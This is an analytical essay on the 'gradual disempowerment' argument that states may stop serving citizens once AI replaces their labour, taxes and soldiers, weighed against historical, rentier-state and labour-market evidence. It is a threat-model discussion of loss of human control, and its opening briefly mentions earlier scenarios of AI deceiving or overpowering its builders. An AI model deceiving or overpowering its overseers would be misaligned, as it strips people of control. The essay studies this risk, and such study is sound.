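# The Gradual Disempowerment argument that states stop serving citizens they no longer need

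## The argument, and why states have needed their citizens

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose control of the institutions that govern them as artificial intelligence takes over more of the work inside those institutions, without any AI system seizing power. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud proposed it in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) restated it that July in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Most earlier work on existential risk from AI dealt with a more sudden loss of control, in which a capable system deceives or overpowers the people who built it. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower process. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests because they could not run without people.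 As AI becomes a better substitute for people in one role after another, these institutions depend on them less, and people's loss of influence could become permanent and might end in human extinction.

A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to look after them, and that reason weakens if it comes to depend on the output of machines instead. The plain-language summary of *Position* gives the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits and so has little incentive to give its citizens representation. This could happen even if AI alignment succeeded, meaning every AI system did what its developers or users intended, because the people directing those systems would still need everyone else less.

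### The terms and the four premises

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways an institution comes to serve people. Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering it, for example by voting. Implicit alignment is the tendency to serve human interests that arises because the institution cannot run without people. Finance officials who fear a collapse in tax receipts, for example, will avoid wrecking household incomes, whatever they think of the households. Both kinds contribute to state responsiveness, which is how far a government's actions follow what its citizens want and need. Economic leverage is the power citizens have because the state would lose something if they stopped working, paying or cooperating.

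The loss can also come in two degrees. Under relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but no longer influence what the government does. A country with excellent hospitals and meaningless elections would be an example. Under absolute disempowerment, people have lost so much influence that they cannot secure basic freedoms or needs. The distinction matters for the objections because evidence that a rich state will keep feeding its people counts against absolute disempowerment but not against relative disempowerment.

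The argument about states comes down to four premises and a conclusion. The numbering is a reconstruction, not the authors' own.

1. States serve their citizens largely because they need them.
2. AI can supply what citizens now supply.
3. Competition and convenience will push states to use AI in this way.
4. Once the need has gone, elections and rights will not keep states responsive.

Conclusion: states will become much less responsive to their citizens, who will lose their influence and may lose their freedoms and livelihoods as well.

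The argument doesn't require anyone to want the outcome. A government that keeps people in jobs that machines do better falls behind one that replaces them, and each replacement can look sensible on its own. Premise 1 is a claim about history that historians and political scientists have studied for decades. The word "largely" in it matters because if need explains only part of why governments serve people, ending the need removes only that part of the reason.

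### What states take from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* names several things that states get from their citizens, including labour, taxes and military service. A modern economy needs literate, healthy workers, so a government that wants growth has a reason to pay for schools and clinics, and workers can strike for more. A government that relies on taxes benefits when its people prosper, and taxpayers can use that reliance to bargain. Governments that asked millions of men to risk their lives in war often had to offer something in return, including the vote.

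No government can watch everyone, so it relies on most people to file honest tax returns and obey the law voluntarily. People do this more readily when they think the government is fair. Rulers also need officials, police and soldiers to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse to falsify a count or fire on a crowd. The possibility of refusal restrains rulers even in countries without elections.

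Gradual Disempowerment gives South Korea and Taiwan as examples. Both industrialised under authoritarian governments that invested in schooling, and both democratised once they had a large educated workforce. South Korea restored direct presidential elections in 1987 after mass protests. Taiwan lifted martial law the same year and held its first direct presidential election in 1996. This sequence fits premise 1, but the need for skilled workers is one of several possible causes, since both countries were also growing rich and relied on the United States for their security.

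### Taxes, war and the power to refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* cites a 1990 book by the sociologist Charles Tilly for the link between war, taxes and rights, but he had already set out the core of the theory in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*. There, Tilly (1985) compared early European rulers to racketeers who sell protection, partly against dangers they create themselves. A ruler needs men, food and money to fight rivals, takes them from the population, and builds tax offices, courts and police to take them regularly. As war grows more expensive, rulers demand more. British taxes, for example, rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers made concessions, including guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which limited what later rulers could do.

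Tilly contrasted this history with that of states that emerged from decolonisation. Many got their weapons and military expertise from foreign powers, so their rulers had less need to bargain with the population for the means of force. Their armies overshadowed every other organisation in the country. Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar, with AI in the place of the foreign patron.

The essay offers little evidence, and Tilly acknowledged that it came with "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". Its account of concessions also depends on resistance, and a state's need for its citizens does not by itself make them resist. The many rebellions of Tudor England changed political institutions far less than the revolution of the 1640s, which much of the gentry supported.

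Tilly's 1990 book makes the same point by comparing regions. In the Italian city-states, merchants held wealth that they could hide or move, so rulers had to share power to obtain it. In Russia, the crown and the landed nobility lived off peasants who could not leave, and took what they wanted by force. The peasants were held in serfdom even though Russian rulers depended on them about as heavily as any government has depended on anyone. Premise 1 therefore needs to be amended to say that states have tended to serve people they needed who could also hold something back.

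The political scientist Margaret Levi has studied when people withhold cooperation from governments. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) uses the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" for cases where the law compels people but they comply out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. She uses "contingent consent" for cases where a government asks for something voluntary, such as enlistment. In her account, people judge a government trustworthy when it keeps its promises, follows procedures that seem fair by the standards of the place and time, and shows that it can and will punish free-riders.

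The January paper cites Levi and Sacks's *Legitimating beliefs* (2009), which used survey data from sub-Saharan Africa and found support for the view that effective and fair governments gain legitimacy, and with it the ability to secure compliance without heavy monitoring or punishment. This is evidence that fairness leads to compliance, but Premise 1 depends on the reverse claim, that rulers become fair because they want compliance. Rulers do have that incentive, since governing by consent costs less than putting an inspector in every shop, but it would shrink if AI made inspection cheap. A bargain over taxes may also leave out most citizens, because in Levi's 1988 theory of revenue, rulers do best by making targeted concessions to large taxpayers who can easily evade.

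Her account of American labour raises a further difficulty. Union membership among private-sector workers fell from over 35 percent in 1954 to 6.4 percent in 2016, and Levi reports that real wages fell in recent decades even as productivity grew. American employers needed workers throughout. The Scandinavian countries needed their workers no more than the United States did, yet they resisted the same turn in economic policy more. Levi attributes the difference to political choices and to beliefs about what employers and governments owe people. Those choices and beliefs changed a great deal while the need for workers stayed roughly the same.

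### Schools for obedience

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argued in 2022 that much of mass schooling began as a way to teach the next generation to obey, although it looks like the clearest case of a state serving the people it needs as workers. In Europe and Latin America, most children were already in primary school before democracy arrived. Paglayan collected enrolment rates for 40 countries in the two regions from 1828 to 2015, and compared countries that went through a civil war with countries that did not. In the twelve wars that took place under non-democratic rule, average enrolment was 20 percent beforehand, and she estimates that war raised it by a further 11.2 percentage points within 20 years. Her explanation is that mass violence frightened elites into building the schools.

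She traces the steps in Chile, where rebels in the northern mining province of Atacama raised a force in 1859 that at first outnumbered government troops four to one. President Manuel Montt had mentioned primary schools only briefly in his addresses to Congress in 1857 and 1858. One month after the war, he blamed the disorder on the ignorance of the masses and called a system of common schools the most urgent task before Congress. Bills for a national system had failed in 1843 and 1849, but Congress passed this one within a year or so. The government then concentrated its new schools in Atacama. Schooling expanded much less in neighbouring Coquimbo, another mining province, where the government had put down the rebels easily. This is evidence against the idea that the state was training miners. The government was not appeasing the rebels either, since they wanted the Church out of public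 affairs and the new schools taught Catholic doctrine.

The cross-country estimate is open to doubt because it assumes that nothing else set the war-torn countries apart in those years, which Paglayan herself calls a strong assumption. She also leaves open whether the schools made anyone obedient. Her evidence on motive is firmer, but it supports only half of premise 1. These rulers needed the population's acquiescence and spent a great deal to get it, but that dependence did not make them responsive. The schools followed the rulers' wishes, and Chilean officials believed that most parents were indifferent to the schools.

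Demand for labour explains schooling better in the twentieth century, including in the East Asian industrial drives of the 1950s, which lends support to the paper's two examples. It explains England poorly, because England led the Industrial Revolution but trailed the rest of Europe in primary schooling.

### Why rulers gave people the vote

An autocrat can provide schooling, but extending the vote is harder to explain because it hands over power. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a literature review written with automation in mind, finds three explanations for why elites extended the vote. It concentrates on transitions that rulers led or helped along.

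One explanation for the extension of the vote is economic development. Growth often narrowed the gap between rich and poor and made capital easier to move abroad, so the rich had less to fear from the taxes that poorer voters might impose. Another explanation is war, because governments needed willing recruits for mass armies and money to equip them. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. The third explanation is that educated workers became more valuable to industry, although von Knebel notes that the gains from educating them took decades to arrive and were spread so widely that a single factory owner had little reason to push for education.

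The explanations from war and skilled labour are versions of premise 1, but the explanation from development is not. In that explanation, elites tolerated democracy because they came to have less to lose from it, which could be true even if they needed nobody. AI could still reverse this by concentrating wealth and so giving the rich more to lose from democracy, but that is a different route from the one in the four premises.

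Fear of revolt is the disputed reason for states to serve their citizens. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany widened the franchise to head off unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the British reform, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel counters that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and it still took NATO air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. The review concludes that fear of removal was probably not the driving force behind modern democracy.

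Gun ownership is a poor measure of that fear, however. Strikers and crowds can paralyse a city without owning guns, and a government may make concessions to prevent even an uprising that its army would certainly crush. Montt's government plainly feared its population, but it responded with schools and catechisms and continued to let few people vote. Fear of revolt seems to have been real in many places without reliably leading to democracy.

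The dispute bears directly on the argument about AI, because people who have lost their jobs can still revolt. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, replacing workers with AI would not free rulers from public pressure unless AI also replaced, or greatly strengthened, the police and soldiers who protect them.

### Winning the vote and keeping it

Premise 4 is about whether elections and rights survive, while the history above is mostly about how people obtained them. Von Knebel rightly treats these questions separately, because the conditions that prompt a concession, such as a war or labour shortage, often pass, and rulers could then try to take it back. The review attributes democracy's staying power to three advantages over autocracy. Democracies grow faster, with GDP per head about 20 percent higher after a transition, though studies disagree on whether they innovate more. They have tended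 to win their wars, perhaps because they choose them more carefully. They also handle information better than centralised regimes such as the Soviet Union did.

So even if people won the vote because states needed mass armies, they need not lose it when those armies end. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither country then narrowed the franchise. This is good evidence against a crude version of premise 4, in which each right lasts only as long as the need that produced it. It is weaker evidence against the full version, because both governments still needed workers and taxpayers. Individuals such as retirees routinely outlive their economic usefulness to the state, but whole populations have not, with the partial exception of those in rentier states, which rely mainly on outside income such as oil revenue.

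The three advantages also offer limited reassurance. They explain why democratic countries have done better than their rivals, but von Knebel expects AI to erode them, for instance by letting autocrats process information centrally on a scale that Soviet planners could not. Nor do they explain why a particular government holds an election it expects to lose. That depends on courts, parties, habits and shared beliefs. Levi argues that competent and fair administration is not enough to make a government legitimate, and that people must also accept the justification for who holds power. If officials and soldiers accept that justification, they may keep obeying election results after the economic reasons for doing so have weakened.

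Such beliefs have failed even in states that still needed their people. Von Knebel cites a count of 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study in the same review found that only about a fifth of democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid breakdown. Those governments still relied on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Their citizens' economic leverage did not save their institutions, which makes premise 1 look overstated, but it also means that elections were already fragile while citizens had that leverage.

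## How AI could end the state's need for people

Premises 2 and 3 are about whether AI could take away the leverage citizens still have. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen through tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. Tax revenue is the easiest of the three to quantify.

### A budget without wages

Taxes on employment supplied just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 percent in the United Kingdom, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task a person can). Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to replace much of this revenue as AI systems take over a large part of both labour and innovation.

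Suppose a state raises 100 units of tax in the average proportions for 2023 across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries (*Revenue Statistics 2025*, 2025). Social contributions bring in 25.5 units, personal income tax 23.7, consumption taxes such as VAT 31.3, corporate tax 11.9, and property and other taxes 7.6. Only part of the personal income tax comes from wages, because people also pay it on pensions, savings and business income. The OECD (2025) breaks down income tax for 29 countries, and in 15 of them wages supplied between 60 and 80 percent. If the share is 70 percent, wages account for 16.6 units of income tax and, with social contributions added, for 42.1 of the 100 units.

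The second step uses invented figures. Suppose wages fall to a tenth of their old level while the tax rates on them stay the same. Taxes on wages drop from 42.1 units to 4.2. Suppose also that workers lose 100 units of take-home pay, and the state replaces it in full so that people can keep spending. Public services still cost 100 units, so the state now needs 200. It raises the shortfall from companies, which by this point means mainly the owners of AI.

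| Source of revenue | OECD average, 2023 | Invented case: wages at a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Social contributions and income tax on wages | 42.1 | 4.2 |
| Income tax on other income | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Consumption taxes | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| Property and other taxes | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Corporate tax | 11.9 | 149.8 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

Consumption taxes still raise 31.3 units, but if they take a fifth of what people spend, 20 of those units come out of the 100 that the state itself pays people. The state has to find that 100 somewhere else before it can collect the 20. Italy already does something similar on a smaller scale, collecting 29.6 percent of its personal income tax on pensions and social benefits, many of which the state pays. Without the returned money, companies supply 149.8 of the remaining 180 units, or 83 percent, up from 12 percent before.

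The extra corporate tax is 137.9 units, exactly what employers saved by no longer paying those wages and the taxes on them. If the economy had not grown, the state would have to take the entire saving. The arrangement is affordable only if AI makes the economy much larger or the payments are much smaller than the wages they replace.

The state in this example now depends on the owners of AI instead of on workers. Those owners can bargain because capital is highly mobile, as Dorrell points out, so a government that taxes it heavily may drive it away. A government that relies on that tax revenue may also come to answer to a narrower set of corporate interests. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about people in general losing influence, but this part of its argument could just as easily end in power concentration, with a few owners gaining the influence everyone else has lost. *AI's Economy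 and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) describes an early form of the problem, in which AI's computing needs have already concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators. A government could avoid depending on private owners by owning the AI itself, but it would then depend on the people who run it.

### Would people still have work worth paying for?

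The budget example assumes that wages would collapse, which many economists doubt. Their main reason is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or teach 10 lessons in an hour, while a person can manage one contract or one lesson. In the time the AI system takes to teach a lesson, it could draft 10 contracts. The person gives up only one contract to teach a lesson, so the AI system's owner gains by hiring the person to teach it for anything less than the value of 10 contracts. This holds as long as computing time is scarce enough that using it for lessons means drafting fewer contracts.

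In an interview released in January 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, Duvenaud accepted the principle but said it leaves out the transaction costs of recruiting a person, checking their work and correcting their mistakes. In the example above, the two sides can gain at most the value of nine contracts from a lesson, so the deal is not worth making if hiring a person costs more than that. Duvenaud compared people in such an economy to 12-year-olds, whom employers would not want even at a dollar an hour. He also expects that using a person for something important, such as surgery, will come to look irresponsible once machines do it better.

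His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that machines might eventually do the same work for less than it costs to feed a person. I think this is the stronger point against the objection, because comparative advantage guarantees only that some wage exists, and that wage may be too low to live on or to provide much tax revenue. A population could stay fully employed at very low wages and still lose most of its economic leverage.

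How far wages would fall depends on how much AI can do and how quickly. Dorrell reports a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if there is a limit to the complexity of human work and machines reach it. Wages can also collapse before full automation if automation outpaces the investment that would create new work. The economist Daniel Susskind, whom Dorrell also cites, thinks people may keep some jobs for humans, either by choice, as in teaching, art and therapy, or out of a sense of moral obligation, as in medicine and politics. Such jobs could protect livelihoods without giving workers much power over the state, because a strike by therapists, for example, would hardly reduce the revenue of a state funded by AI profits.

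### What has happened to jobs so far

AI's effects on employment so far are small enough that economists disagree about whether they exist. The strongest evidence concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent in relative terms, while employment among experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work rather than assists with it, and they remained after the researchers excluded technology companies.

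More recent work suggests that the problem is slower hiring. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that American unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially for the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs any faster. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, also suggested that AI's effect may be showing up in slower hiring.

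Other economists looked for an effect in 2026 and did not find one. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August, when unemployment among new graduates is usually high. It did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but fell outside the official count did not change the result. Fairlie and Wu also compared occupations, which could reveal a problem in a few of them that an average for all graduates would hide. The link they reported was with how easily a job can be done remotely. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

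The evidence on labour's share of income is even less informative about AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as stable at around 60 percent for over a century, while the OECD counts a declining labour share among the long-term changes in its member countries. Neither source attributes a change to AI.

Governments still rely heavily on taxing wages. The average tax take in OECD countries reached a record 34.1 percent of GDP in 2024. Income tax on wages grew as a share of GDP in 18 of 29 countries between 2011 and 2023, although it shrank as a share of all income tax in two-thirds of them. These figures are too old to rule out a shift in the past two years, but they show how far most states were from the hypothetical budget.

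Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that about 10 people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work, EconoTimes reported. He was judging what is possible, and his estimate does not mean anyone has lost a job. Forecasts for the wider economy are even less settled, and *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* shows that current models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable.

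### Police, soldiers and the law

People who pay no tax can still revolt, so the security forces matter at least as much to the argument as taxes do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments are restrained by the chance that police and soldiers will refuse an order. They add that a government that badly mistreats the communities its soldiers come from risks a coup, or an uprising that the army does nothing to stop.

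Automated forces would weaken both restraints, since a machine has no relatives in the crowd and obeys whoever controls it. A government that used surveillance to predict unrest and identify the organisers could also stop a demonstration before anyone had to decide whether to fire on it. Duvenaud gave the example of the Canadian truckers who drove to the capital during the pandemic and honked their horns for weeks to protest against a vaccine requirement. He argued that once trucks drive themselves, nobody will have a truck to bring to such a protest.

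All of this is a forecast, since no state yet polices or defends itself without people. Automating this work would also create a new danger for rulers. Duvenaud pointed out that anyone who attempts a coup today has to persuade many commanders and soldiers to join. With an army of robots, it might be enough to control the few accounts that give the orders. As with taxes, the government would come to depend on a few people instead of many.

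The legal channel is different because law is more a way for citizens to hold the state to its promises than something the state takes from them. Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI systems drafting legislation, interpreting it and even deciding cases. Officials and judges would have less discretion, and the rules could grow too complex for a person to understand. Someone refused a benefit might face thousands of pages of regulations that one AI system had written and another had applied, and would need a third to work out whether they had grounds for an appeal.

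I find this the weakest of the three channels. The law is already too complex for most people who cannot afford a lawyer, and cheap legal advice from AI could make it easier to challenge a decision. Kulveit and colleagues do not weigh that benefit against the added complexity. Their concern is better founded where a government both writes the rules and controls the AI tools citizens use to contest them.

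### Why governments would adopt it

Premise 3 is that states will use AI in these ways even though they could choose not to. Kulveit and colleagues give three incentives. The first is rivalry between states. If only some countries keep human soldiers, officials and workers, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have lost the most influence. The second is efficient administration. AI systems can work around the clock, apply rules consistently and, in the long run, cost less than civil servants. The third is control. As long as a government controls its AI systems, they will not take bribes, build their own power base or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

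Rivalry and efficiency could end the state's need for people without anyone intending it. A minister who automates a benefits office wants shorter queues, and a general who buys autonomous drones wants to win battles with fewer casualties. Neither is considering how many people the state no longer needs. The desire for control fits this account less well, since a ruler who replaces the police because they might refuse to shoot is deliberately removing a restraint, even if the wider consequences are unplanned.

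It is also uncertain how much competition between countries would constrain governments. Wiblin doubted that it would be fierce enough to make leaders take away their citizens' political freedom. Duvenaud described a related disagreement at a conference he helped organise. One speaker argued that competition limits what states can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant responded with a model in which two rival powers reach a stable balance while both spend heavily on welfare. The model covers only two powers, but it shows that competition need not push welfare spending to the minimum.

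Workers can slow adoption as well. Dorrell cites American dockworkers, who won protections against fully automated equipment but not the total ban on automation they sought, and Hollywood screenwriters, who won limits on AI in scriptwriting after striking for nearly five months in 2023. Both groups succeeded because employers still needed them, so workers may have to win such protections before AI can do their work.

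### Living on payments from the state

A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, could replace lost wages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it could solve this economic problem by making the political one worse, which they call shifting the burden. Citizens who live on the payment would have little economic leverage over the government, which could cut the payment or attach conditions to it.

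In the January interview, Duvenaud went further and argued that if a state payment is the only income most people have, the way to get richer is to persuade the government to pay your group more. Many people would become, in effect, full-time activists. People who earn their own living can get richer without making anyone else poorer, but when groups share a fixed fund, every increase for one leaves less for the others, so each has a reason to argue that the others' way of life deserves less. Duvenaud thinks governments would find this pressure intolerable, particularly if 30 or 40 percent of the population had the time to block roads all day. At present, a government that restricts people's movements damages its own economy by keeping them from work. It would lose that reason to leave them free once it no longer needed their work.

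Wiblin pointed out that this argument has people losing political power even as they gain more time and better tools for using it. Duvenaud agreed that their effectiveness would provoke the crackdown. But a government may want to suppress a movement and be unable to, so his conclusion depends on automated police and soldiers arriving before the activists win lasting protections. He also conceded that the fund need not be fixed in size, since people could campaign together for larger payments for everyone.

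Pensioners in rich democracies rely heavily on state payments, but they have plenty of free time and vote in large numbers, and governments try to win their support. This counts against the idea that depending on the state must make people powerless. However, pensioners live among a majority who still work and expect to draw a pension one day.

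## Rentier states as evidence

Pensioners depend on a state that other people's work still pays for. Oil states are a harder test because some have run schools, hospitals and armies for decades while collecting little tax from anyone. They have come closer than any other states to not needing their citizens' money, so their record is the best available evidence of how such a state treats people.

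### Living on rent

The economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. He used it for states that receive large rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Rent here means income from owning something scarce, such as an oilfield. As Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, he ended the essay by observing that these governments could grow without taxing their citizens. That made them more independent, and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

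Hazem Beblawi tightened the definition in *The Rentier State*, a 1987 volume he edited with Giacomo Luciani. He required that the rent come from abroad and go directly to the state, and that only a few people help produce it while everyone else spends or distributes it. Other writers summarized the political lesson as "no representation without taxation," a reversal of the American colonists' slogan.

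Kulveit and colleagues cite the 1987 volume but give rentier states only a few sentences. They draw two mechanisms from it. People who pay no tax engage less with politics, and rulers with money to distribute can keep the loyalty of the groups they most need to stay in power, such as social elites and the military. Political scientists have tested both ideas, with mixed results.

### Does paying tax make people demand more?

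The political scientist John Waterbury doubted the link between tax and political demands. He acknowledged that harsh taxes had caused revolts in the Middle East, but saw little sign that taxpayers there had gone on to press for democracy, as Ross (2001) notes in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*. Historical comparisons can't easily settle the question, because people who pay tax differ in many other ways from people who don't, so several researchers have run experiments.

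The largest change in real taxation came in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government launched the city's first citywide property tax campaign and randomly chose which of 356 neighbourhoods to include. Collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on each house and asked the owner to pay on the spot. Owners in the other neighbourhoods were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, but almost none did. Weigel found in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* that the campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. It also made people about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a government town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 percent. The effect was still present some eight months after the collectors' visits, even though taking part cost the average person about a day's household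 income.

However, the people who paid were no more likely to take part than those who didn't. Participation was associated with being on the tax register. Many speakers at the meetings offered to pay in future if the government provided better services, and one asked why anyone should pay while erosion threatened the neighbourhood and officials did nothing. Weigel concludes that bargaining explains the results best. If so, an AI-funded state could not preserve the effect by charging everyone a token sum, because citizens can only bargain with money the government needs.

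The experiment also tested what happens when a tax is introduced, whereas the argument about AI concerns what happens when taxes disappear. ICTD, a research centre on taxation, cautions that a first tax campaign cannot show whether the effect fades as people get used to paying. The campaign also cannot show whether people who have voted for generations would lose interest in politics once they stopped paying taxes.

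*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler, 2012) directly compared the effects of taxes and windfalls on 1,863 adults from 93 villages in Blora, an oil-rich district of Indonesia, in the months before a local election. One group paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes. The other paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. The tax group was 5 percentage points more willing to monitor the budget and 6 points more likely to use a postcard to signal dissatisfaction with the incumbent. It was no more likely to take part in politics overall.

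Paler also gave some people in both groups new information about government spending. The share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed rose by 44 percentage points, about as much in the windfall group as in the tax group. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) concluded that people cared just as much about misused windfalls once they knew about them, so windfalls seem to have made people less curious about the budget but no more tolerant of misuse.

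Later work in Ghana and Uganda found even less. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, ran the same experiment on large representative samples in both countries and a similar one on more than 500 members of parliament. The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), reports that roughly half of citizens acted to monitor the government's spending, whether the money came from taxes, oil or foreign aid. The politicians expected no difference either. One possible reason is that value-added tax is included in the price of goods, so people don't notice paying it. Another is that people already regard oil and aid money as theirs.

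De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Foreign aid, oil revenues, and political accountability*, reported two survey experiments, three laboratory experiments and one field experiment in the same two countries. They mainly compared aid with oil, and found no difference. Taxes made laboratory participants somewhat more willing to punish a leader who misbehaved, but had no significant effect in the surveys. In the field experiment, Ugandans given detailed information about oil or aid money were no less demanding than a control group.

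These results suggest that the first mechanism is weak. Taxes can prompt people to demand more, but the effect is modest and doesn't appear everywhere. The experiments also measured only what citizens did, so they don't show how governments responded. If citizens of an AI-funded state lost their influence, apathy would probably not be the main cause. A government that no longer needed their money could ignore their complaints.

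### Oil and democracy across countries

Cross-country studies examine whether states with oil are less democratic. Ross used data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, inside and outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals showed a similar association, but those of other commodities did not. This contrast fits rentier theory well, because farming needs many workers and its income goes mostly to private growers, while a mine or an oilfield needs few workers and governments can capture most of the profit.

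Ross also found at least limited support for three explanations. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend heavily on patronage, and they can pay for stronger internal security forces. Oil-based growth may fail to bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to accompany democracy elsewhere.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the finding in 2011. They argued that lasting features of certain countries could have made them both dependent on resources and authoritarian, in which case oil was not the cause. When they followed countries over time, they found little evidence of a political resource curse. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that Haber and Menaldo had assumed that oil affects a government immediately and that its effect had stayed the same for 200 years. Aytaç, Mousseau and Örsün (2014), in *Why some countries are immune from the resource curse*,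 report that Haber and Menaldo's core findings did not hold once Andersen and Ross changed those assumptions. The point about timing is persuasive, because multinational companies controlled much of the world's oil income until a wave of nationalisations around the 1970s, and many governments with oil received far less of it before then.

Supporters of the resource curse thesis have also narrowed their claim. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Smith and Waldner go further and confine the curse almost entirely to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that even there, the small states on the eastern shore distort the statistics through survivorship bias, which arises when a sample contains only the cases that lasted. Correcting for it removes the evidence for a curse. They also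 point out that Mexico and Indonesia democratised while producing large amounts of oil, and suggest that oil may have helped stabilise some new democracies.

We can't infer much about whether a democracy would decay from how long dictatorships last. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti studied democratic decay in 2019. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine on AI and the resource curse, Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

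Norway is the best-known example. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) describes a country that had a long democratic tradition, a capable civil service and a strong labour movement before it began producing oil in 1973. Because so many groups had a voice in politics, no narrow interest could seize the oil money. Most voters also had more to gain from public services than from tax cuts, so the government spent the money on services.

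But Norway never stopped needing its people. Oil supplied only about a fifth of government revenue, according to Aytaç and colleagues, and the share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65 percent in 1970 to 80 percent in 2006, as women took up paid work. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall without being corrupted by it, but much weaker evidence that democracy would survive if the state could do without workers.

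Aytaç and colleagues' explanation for Norway's success makes this gap more worrying. In some economies, most people earn their living through contracts with strangers, so they want impartial courts and a government that treats everyone alike. In others, people depend on patrons, and oil money strengthens the patron who controls the state. Across 150 countries between 1973 and 2000, Aytaç and colleagues found the political resource curse only in the patron-based economies. On this account, Norwegians protected their institutions partly because they earned their living in the market. People who lived on payments from an AI-funded state would have less reason to do so.

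### Well-fed but unheard

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently dictatorships can treat people they hardly need. Each country received slightly more than $8,000 in resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, according to figures from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, which was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Oman's ruling family built hospitals with the money, while in Equatorial Guinea the president's small entourage kept most of it.

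Eibl and Hertog think the difference depends on whether rulers faced a credible threat of revolt. They expect an oil-rich ruler to keep the money unless such a threat makes it worth sharing. Sultan Qaboos, who took power in Oman in 1970, spent his first years fighting an insurgency in the southern region of Dhofar. This supports the view that people who can endanger a government can influence it even if it doesn't need their work.

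Oman resembles a case of relative disempowerment, while Equatorial Guinea is closer to absolute disempowerment. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) blurs this distinction by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. Oman's child death rate in 2010 was less than a third of the Middle Eastern average of 32. The Gulf monarchies matter to the argument about AI because they have given their citizens a great deal while allowing them little say.

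Kuwait gave its citizens more say than most rentier states did. Al Khouri (2008), in *Kuwait*, calculated that oil supplied 93 percent of government revenue in the 2007–08 financial year. Yet 70 percent of voters turned out for the lively parliamentary election of May 2008, and parliament questioned ministers about possible corruption. Al Khouri suggested that oil wealth might help democratic habits develop, because a government with enough money to keep the country stable has less need for repression.

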